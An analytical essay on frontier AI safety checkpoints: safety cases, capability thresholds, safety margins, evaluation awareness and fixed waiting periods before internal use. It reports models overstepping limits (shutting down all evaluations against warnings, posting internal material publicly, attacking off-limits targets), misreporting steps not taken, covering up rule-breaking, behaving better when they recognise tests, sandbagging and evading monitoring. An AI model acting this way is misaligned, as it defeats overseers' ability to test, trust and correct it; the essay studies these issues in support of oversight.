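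Defenders can answer that this was a bad safety case, and that putting the argument in writing at least gave investigators specific claims to criticise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies set up processes for both writing and reviewing their cases, and that governments support outside reviewers. OpenAI has adopted some of this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company's guidelines give auditors enough access to check the claims, and that METR is to examine its largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

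The dissent report directly addresses the Nimrod problem by making someone responsible for arguing that the run is unsafe. But it too could become a formality. A colleague who has to write one every month, and whose objections never change anything, will learn to raise small points that the training team can answer in an afternoon. OpenAI could guard against this by occasionally planting a known fault in a safety case, such as an open network connection, and recording whether the dissenter or any reviewer finds it.

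## Safeguards triggered by measured capability

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework ties requirements to a model's measured abilities, whereas the company wants safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model can do. A weak model passes the framework's checks with little delay, so this approach takes much less time than approving every run, provided the company measures abilities correctly and early enough.

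### How OpenAI's thresholds work

OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023, and the company rewrote it in April 2025. The second version has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it is measurable and could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

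Some worrying abilities don't meet all these criteria. OpenAI puts them in "research categories", which it studies without fixed thresholds. They include undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test.

Each tracked category has two thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without people |
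| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | The model can fully automate AI research, or makes a generation's progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

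The High level mainly restricts release until OpenAI has "sufficiently" reduced the risk, though training can continue under tighter security. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development in all three categories until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's requirements are stricter for cybersecurity than for the other categories, even at the High level. Before large-scale internal deployment of a model at this level, OpenAI must protect itself against the model acting on aims nobody intended. A model that is good at hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control every other risk, so it makes sense to require this protection before internal deployment as well as before release.

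OpenAI uses automated tests and slower "deep dives" by experts to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. It can repeat the automated tests for each new version, and the experts also check that these tests measure the right things. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold in a Capabilities Report, and describes the protections and how staff have verified them in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and may recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but leadership makes the final decision.

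This leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The word "sufficiently" could cover a filter that stops 90% of harmful requests or one that stops 99.9%, though the first lets through a hundred times as many.

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, while under pressure to catch up.

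### Astra reaches the Critical level

Before August 2026, OpenAI had never rated a model Critical. Its strongest released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High for cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests on its upcoming model Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

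OpenAI acted before it was certain, pausing any internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also improved the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It now required monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Work that met the requirements could continue.

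Over the next three weeks, OpenAI gathered better evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

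On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. That rating requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the published examples involve only a few, so the company probably extrapolated somewhat. If it did, it chose the more cautious rating.

The rating required protection against outsiders misusing the model and against the model taking harmful, unauthorised actions. The second requirement also applied inside the company. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and placed tempting, off-limits targets nearby. Sol, running without its public safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never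 did. OpenAI also has monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical ability is possible | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls |
| 18 August | Critical ability is still possible | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were on hold |
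| 28 August | No formal rating yet | The large run restarted under new requirements |
| 1 September | Critical, with sufficient safeguards for release | Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The formal rating does not seem to have stopped anything. When OpenAI announced it, the large run had already been going for four days, and OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement. The delays came from the earlier warning and the response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a mere possibility.

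It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule, which required a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. Presumably it treated the requirements it wrote in August as that standard, which is a defensible reading. But OpenAI wrote the standard, graded its own model against it, and had a valuable product that depended on the result.

Astra may also have been at the Critical level for some time before anyone measured it. OpenAI was already training the model in July, since the pause after the break-in halted some of that training. A developer that underestimates a model may also fail to monitor it. The break-in, for example, involved a different model, which OpenAI was not monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

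Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra is also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's case for release relied on both good behaviour and monitoring, and the improvement in behaviour may have come with weaker monitoring. OpenAI had already announced in August that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release.

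### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used a similar mechanism but made a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version set out AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the protections each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

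The promise later became somewhat less strict. Under a pre-2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. Anthropic kept a much narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

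One reason for the change was that the company continued to have difficulty determining when an advanced model had crossed a threshold, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, a news summary. A test can easily clear a weak model that fails at everything. It is much less clear whether the company should stop when a stronger model completes some of the steps towards a weapon but fails at others.

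The other main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. This is a serious objection, because a commitment is useful mainly when it has become hard to keep. If a company can reconsider at that point, outsiders have little reason to rely on the commitment.

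Anthropic can reply that an honest plan is better than a promise it might break, or one that would do harm if kept. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether a long pause by one leading developer would persuade rivals or governments to slow down too, or would only make that developer lose its lead. No leading developer has paused for long enough to show which would happen.

### How the current policies compare

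Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and the third in September 2025. The table compares the third version with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| When does the company repeat its tests? | For major new models, with a wider assessment in Risk Reports, which version 3.0 set at every three to six months | Regularly for its most powerful models, and when a model shows an exceptional jump in ability |
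| Does the policy cover internal deployment? | Yes, including unreleased models | Partly: it requires a safety case for large-scale internal use at the levels for advanced AI research |
| What must stop at a threshold? | Nothing automatically, apart from the narrow promise to delay | Public release, until the company accepts a safety case; a hold on development is possible but not automatic |

On paper, OpenAI's Critical level is stricter than the other two, because it is the only one at which development stops by default. Anthropic looks more closely at internal use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment and discusses unreleased models.

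Anthropic's decisions about thresholds still depend heavily on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz calls them "a function of vibes", though usually good ones. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with looser safeguards on Mythos.) In one biological exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the decision.

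Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about whether it has crossed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz thinks that was enough to cross the threshold. If knowledgeable people can read a threshold so differently, it can't reliably trigger anything, because the company always has a respectable argument for carrying on.

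Companies can also change their thresholds. The August Risk Report lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A better understanding of a risk is a good reason to change a threshold, but outsiders cannot treat the current thresholds as fixed limits.

### How large a safety margin has to be

Even a precise threshold, like a safety case, is limited because nobody can test an ability before a model has it. By the time a test shows Critical hacking ability, the model may have spent weeks in a training environment that staff designed to contain a weaker model.

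Developers usually set an alert below the dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase. If a model narrowly avoided the alert at one test, its effective compute could therefore increase fourfold before the next, and by another 50% while staff completed the tests, without exceeding the margin.

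To see how large the margin must be, suppose a company scores hacking ability from 0 to 100 and considers 80 dangerous. Training raises the score by 2 points a week. The company tests every four weeks, waits one week for the results, and needs another week to put safeguards in place.

In the worst case, the model scores just below the alert level on a test day. Four weeks pass before the next test, and another two before the safeguards are ready. The score rises by 12 points in those six weeks, so the alert level can be no higher than 68. In general:

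margin = rate of improvement × (time between tests + time to respond)

| Improvement per week | Time between tests | Time to respond | Margin needed | Highest safe alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 12 points | 68 |
| 4 points | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 24 points | 56 |
| 4 points | 1 week | 2 weeks | 12 points | 68 |
| 4 points | 1 week | 4 weeks | 20 points | 60 |

If the model improves twice as fast, the company needs twice the margin or much more frequent tests. But more frequent tests don't help with a slow response. The four weeks in the last row are plausible, since OpenAI took three weeks from its first public warning about Astra to restart its largest run under new requirements.

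A company can use a smaller margin if it pauses training as soon as a test result reaches the alert level, because the score then stops rising while staff build the safeguards. In the last row, if results take one week and training stops when they arrive, the margin falls from 20 points to 8. The company can then set the alert level higher, so fewer of its experiments trigger it.

The formula assumes that the test is accurate. If testers may underestimate a model by 10 points, for example because they lack the time to find the best tools for it, the company has to add those 10 points to the margin. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and high computing costs are putting pressure on testers just as models become harder to measure.

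The rate of improvement may also be rising. If scores rose 1.9 times as fast, the 12-point margin in the first row would have to be about 23 points. METR's figure for Anthropic refers to the speed of research, which doesn't translate directly into test scores because progress also depends on computing power. Still, a company that bases its margin on last year's rate of progress will probably make it too small.

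The formula also assumes steady improvement. Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. If a score jumped by 30 points between two tests, none of the margins in the table would be enough.

A company could choose a very large safety margin, but then almost every frontier model would set off the alert, including many that never become dangerous. The threshold would no longer separate risky experiments from harmless ones. It would then be simpler to require strict containment for all frontier training from the start, as OpenAI now does.

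### When a model recognises the test

A margin also can't correct for a model that behaves differently because it knows someone is testing it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

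A model suspecting that it is being tested doesn't prove that the results were wrong. If it suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use. Reviewers need to know how often the model is suspicious in real use, and whether suspicion changes what it does.

One Anthropic measure comes closer to answering the second question. Its investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that they found strong signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether treating situations as tests made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

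A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

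peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. It tried only the change that had seemed most telling in earlier work, and real tests rarely announce themselves so plainly. The result is good evidence that Fable 5.2 can change its behaviour in this way, but not of how often it does.

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass a checkpoint it would otherwise fail. Suppose a company allows staff to use a model only if it takes forbidden shortcuts in fewer than 10% of test runs. The model does so 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and it recognises 96% of tests. The company will measure a rate of about 8% (0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%) and approve the model. But if the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary work, its rate there could be about four times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the 8% estimate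 more precise but no closer to the rate in ordinary work.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AI Security Institute's own incident by re-creating the test. As in the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 often argued wrongly that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. In these cases, models behaved worse when they believed they were being tested, so a developer can't assume that a model that suspects a test will behave well.

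Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise a reviewer could dismiss almost any bad result from a model that suspects a test 96% of the time.

A model cannot fake a working attack on a browser, so Astra's results would count even if it knew that OpenAI was testing it. Tests of ability have a different weakness because a model could fail them on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find a method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. Using the upper limit is safer, but it sets off the alert earlier and delays more harmless work.

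A high score on a dangerous ability, or clear misbehaviour in a test, is fairly strong evidence for stopping. When a company lets work continue past a capability checkpoint, it relies on a low score or a clean record, which is much weaker evidence for continuing. The company can partly make up for this by limiting a newly approved model's access at first and comparing its behaviour in real work with the test results. That comparison needs reliable monitoring, and the AI Security Institute finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

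## Fixed waiting periods before a new model is used

A company that doubts its own measurements can set a checkpoint based on time instead. Staff may test a new model as much as they like, but may not use it for their work until a fixed period has passed. Anthropic has tried a wait of one day and has promised one of 14 days. Other proposals go up to nine months.

### One day: the review of Mythos Preview

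Anthropic used to let staff work with a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. In February 2026, it added a 24-hour wait for Claude Mythos Preview, because training had shown a large jump in ability and it worried that a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its systems. During the wait, only a small group of testers had access to the first usable version, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself.

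The testers ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. An automated questioner tested the model in many scenarios, and researchers repeated this while suppressing the model's internal signs that it suspected a test. Other assessments covered sandbagging, the ability to evade safeguards, and how much the model could work out without writing anything down. The team also replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

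The team then wrote a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The leaders could have kept the model out of the staff tools for longer, but the block applied only to those tools, so a bad result would not in itself have stopped the training.

The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued aims of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was already better than its predecessor at secret side tasks, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or handed in proofs it knew to be wrong.

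The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model on 24 February. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a particular evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

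Anthropic later called the review a coarse check for the most acute dangers. It concluded that testers should have rehearsed on an earlier snapshot to sort out technical problems, and that they had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions, which were the company's main concern. An automated questioner has trouble simulating a very long session convincingly. A small group of testers also can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, and the 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still considered the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

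A longer review would have solved only some of these problems. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up its own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Testers would need at least three million realistic transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, whether they had a day or a month to produce them. For other faults, a day is too short. The test runs in which Claude models broke into outside companies involved up to 34 hours of activity, so the longest could not have finished within a 24-hour review.

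### Fourteen days: a wait before capabilities research

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer wait that covers a narrower use. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company calls this an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the wait as one of several voluntary steps towards rules that Amodei would like to see in law.

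Safety, security and alignment work is allowed to continue during the 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Because the commitment names only capabilities research, it also seems to allow everything else, including staff work on products and release to customers on the first day.

The 24-hour review was meant to protect Anthropic's systems from a new model, while the 14-day wait concerns the models that come after it. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. He suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

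Staff will have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which won't always be obvious. Amodei describes a spectrum from models that write code for filtering data, as Anthropic's have done for years, to models that build their successors unaided. For example, using a new model to search training environments for broken tasks is safety work, but it will probably also make the next model more capable.

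The commitment also leaves unclear whether an unfinished snapshot has to wait at all. The 14 days run from the end of training, but staff were using Mythos Preview well before Anthropic had finished it.

### Anna Wang's proposal

Nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay, Anna Wang (2026) suggested a separate waiting period for each model snapshot in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the weights changes, and files it with an auditor. For a set number of calendar days, the company may use that snapshot only for safety testing. The auditor can later use the hash to check which snapshot is in use, without needing a copy of the model.

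A legislature would set the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Wang expects the wait to grow because stronger models have begun to show problems that are hard to find quickly, such as those that arise when many copies work together, a task takes a long time, or a model has a memory.

Training can continue during the waiting period. Wang considered blocking training too, but thought developers would then take fewer snapshots for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate unused during the delay, and the next model might improve in one large jump.

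Suppose a developer files a model snapshot every Monday, and each must wait 10 days before use. The snapshot from 1 March becomes available on 11 March, and the one from 8 March on 18 March. Training continues throughout, and the newest model available to staff is always between 10 and 17 days old. With a 90-day wait, that model would be between 90 and 97 days old, and about 13 snapshots would be waiting at any time. A safety team could not test all of them thoroughly, so it would have to choose which ones to focus on.

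The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any snapshot in it is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. It exempts models below an absolute capability threshold. A developer that says a model is not covered, and later finds that it is, would face a penalty, which Wang leaves others to set.

Wang's rule compares each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so a developer can't avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into small steps. Suppose "substantially" means 5 points on some scale, and a developer produces a series of snapshots that each gain 2 points. The third is 6 points above the last model that waited, so it has to wait too. If each snapshot were compared with the one before, none would have to wait.

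The waiting period has an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a corrected one that could counter it, the auditor can authorise early use of that one snapshot, solely to respond to the incident. The body responsible for the rules must then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time.

The exception doesn't cover the more common case in which testers find a fault on the ninth day and the developer retrains the model to remove it. The repaired model has new weights and a new hash, so it must wait another 10 days, while the faulty one becomes available the next morning. With a 90-day wait, this could seriously discourage repairs. Wang mentions the possibility of counting the wait from an earlier snapshot that is "sufficiently similar" to the one the company finally uses, though someone would then have to judge whether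 the two are similar enough.

### Nine months, or until public release

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has discussed a much longer wait. In the version Wang quotes, only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist with AI research. In early December 2026, that would have ruled out every model trained since early March, and Anthropic's researchers could have used an early version of Mythos Preview at best. Nine months is far longer than testing requires, and the group mainly intends the wait to slow AI progress.

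elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also for the project, consider a variant in which researchers may use a newer model if it is no more capable than those from several months ago. They tentatively rate such lags as about equal to, or slightly worse than, a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on capabilities research. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has more effect in the long run, so ideally they would have both.

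In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Jacob Brinton argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. A model's public release, rather than a fixed waiting period, would then determine when a company could start using it. Outsiders could see roughly what the companies were working with, and Brinton thinks this would also make the race between companies less intense.

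The argument draws on a chart from METR's report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The chart compares public models with internal snapshots, and METR dates each snapshot from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton calculates from the chart that the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on AECI, an index of general capability, between late February and late September 2026. The gap was 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model.

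Points on an index are hard to convert into time, but two dates give some idea. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February. EconoTimes dates the system card of Fable 5, a comparable model for general use, to 9 June, 15 weeks later. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic's researchers would have waited until then, more than seven times as long as under the 14-day commitment.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes combining the two ideas by barring anyone from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow because release takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research, and a company racing towards superintelligence has less and less reason to do it. As progress speeds up,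 a delay of the same number of weeks would also leave public models further behind.

Patel mainly argues that if a company doesn't trust its alignment and monitoring enough to release a model to the public, it certainly shouldn't trust them while the model builds its successor. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model itself but weaker for misuse. A company may hold a model back because it fears a stranger will use it to design a weapon, and its own researchers are much less likely to try. Patel allows for some of this, since companies could still take time to build safeguards before release and could make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research.

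*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on a secondary blog of the AI Futures Project, advises against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps using the model and only the public has to wait.

| Rule | What has to wait | For how long | What the model may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview | Wide staff use in agentic tools | 24 hours | Tests by a small group |
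| Anthropic's commitment | Capabilities research | 14 days | Safety work, and apparently all other work |
| Wang | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Safety tests and further training |
| AI Futures Project | AI research | Nine months | Other work |
| Brinton | Internal research | Until public release | Whatever is needed for release |
| Patel | Building a successor | 90 days of public use | Work for the public |

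### Why fix the length in advance

A fixed waiting period leaves little to argue about, unlike the capability threshold that Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagreed over. Because the wait ends on a set date, an executive who wants to use the model sooner can't justify it by reinterpreting a test result.

A fixed minimum should also make testers' work easier. When a whole company is waiting for their answer, every extra check delays their colleagues. If the waiting period is 14 days anyway, rushing the tests doesn't let anyone use the model sooner, and a tester who notices something odd on the third day can spend a week investigating it.

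Some problems take time to appear. In 14 days a team could run almost ten 34-hour sessions one after another, using each result to adjust the next set-up, and many more in parallel. OpenAI notes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so short tests probably understate how often such models misbehave.

A waiting period helps only if somebody uses the time. If the testers finish in two days and return to other work, the remaining 12 days delay research without helping anyone find problems. A waiting period alone also doesn't require the model to pass any tests. The model goes into use on the fifteenth day even if nobody has read the test results or the results were bad. Anthropic's 24-hour review was better designed in this respect because the model stayed blocked until research leaders had reviewed a recommendation.

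An objection that is harder to answer is that a strict wait rules out the kind of use that reveals the worst faults. Mythos Preview's serious incidents and the failures of OpenAI's long-running model both came to light when staff gave the models real work. Under Wang's rule, testers would have to imitate that work. Anthropic's 14-day commitment lets staff give the model most real work, so the company can learn from that use before the model works on its successor, but this also exposes internal systems to a model that nobody has observed for long. Patel's version would supply by far the most evidence, perhaps enough to find behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, but it would let the public encounter that behaviour.

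A fixed wait still requires judgement at the start, when someone decides whether the rule applies. Anthropic's commitment covers a model that "advances the frontier", and a company could describe a new model as a minor update to an old one. Research teams would have little reason to do this to avoid a two-week wait, but a strong reason to try it if the wait were 90 days. A long wait therefore needs an outside auditor and a real penalty much more than a short one does.

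### How much speed a wait costs

Research doesn't stop during a wait, because staff can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *s* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days they do *w* days' work at the old speed, which would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model. The wait therefore costs them:

lost time = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by a little over one day. If it doubles the speed of research, the setback is seven days. This is an advantage over a blanket pause, because the setback grows with the size of the improvement, and a hidden fault would matter most after a large advance.

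The delays add up over several generations, because each late model also delays its successor. Two 2026 analyses estimate the total effect of keeping a waiting period in force until AI reaches certain milestones: *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, by Gould and Bostock ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence).

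| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their broad agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation.

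In September, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits he now proposes would add less time than that, because research would continue with a model only slightly behind the newest.

### Is 14 days worth anything?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He calculates that the waits would add only 84 days (6 × 14), even if no progress happened during them and six more generations of Claude remained before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI. The modelled delay of 37 days is less than half of that. Häggström also objects that Amodei would adopt the longer wait only if competitors had to do the same. He believes that a company on course for catastrophe should take any chance of delaying it, whatever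 its rivals do.

Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also thinks a company can influence others by example. In the essay, he says he asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. If this works for waiting periods, a 14-day wait at one company could lead to longer waits at several. This argument is optimistic, and nobody can check it until another developer adopts a waiting period.

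Lifland takes a middle position, calling the effect "non-negligible" and the practice useful but recommending a longer wait. Practice does seem valuable, because Anthropic will have to decide which models count, when training ends and which research has to stop, and it is better to discover disagreements about these decisions during a two-week wait than a 90-day one. Others would learn much more from the experiment if the company published those decisions and what its testers found in the second week that they had missed in the first.

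### The six-week delay to the next model

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the phase in which a model learns to predict text. This delay is separate from the 14-day wait, which begins only after training. Anthropic wanted time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay.

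The company has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from work on training and running models, and plans to move more than 100 others. They include several of its most senior capabilities leaders, EconoTimes reports. Other research and development continues.

That last point largely explains why Lifland expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the industry reaches dangerous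 capabilities.

The small estimate also matters less if the delay is meant to secure the weights, because their security depends on how much security work Anthropic finishes before training begins. The company will reassess its progress by January and may extend the delay if it has not met its standards.

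## What outsiders can see: disclosure law and assessors inside the companies

Outsiders will have to take Anthropic's word for whether its staff respect the 14-day wait. The same is true of nearly every arrangement described so far, because outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. Governments can change this by requiring reports on internal work, and companies can do so by letting independent assessors examine their systems and records.

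### California's reporting rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known American law on frontier AI. The idea behind it is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

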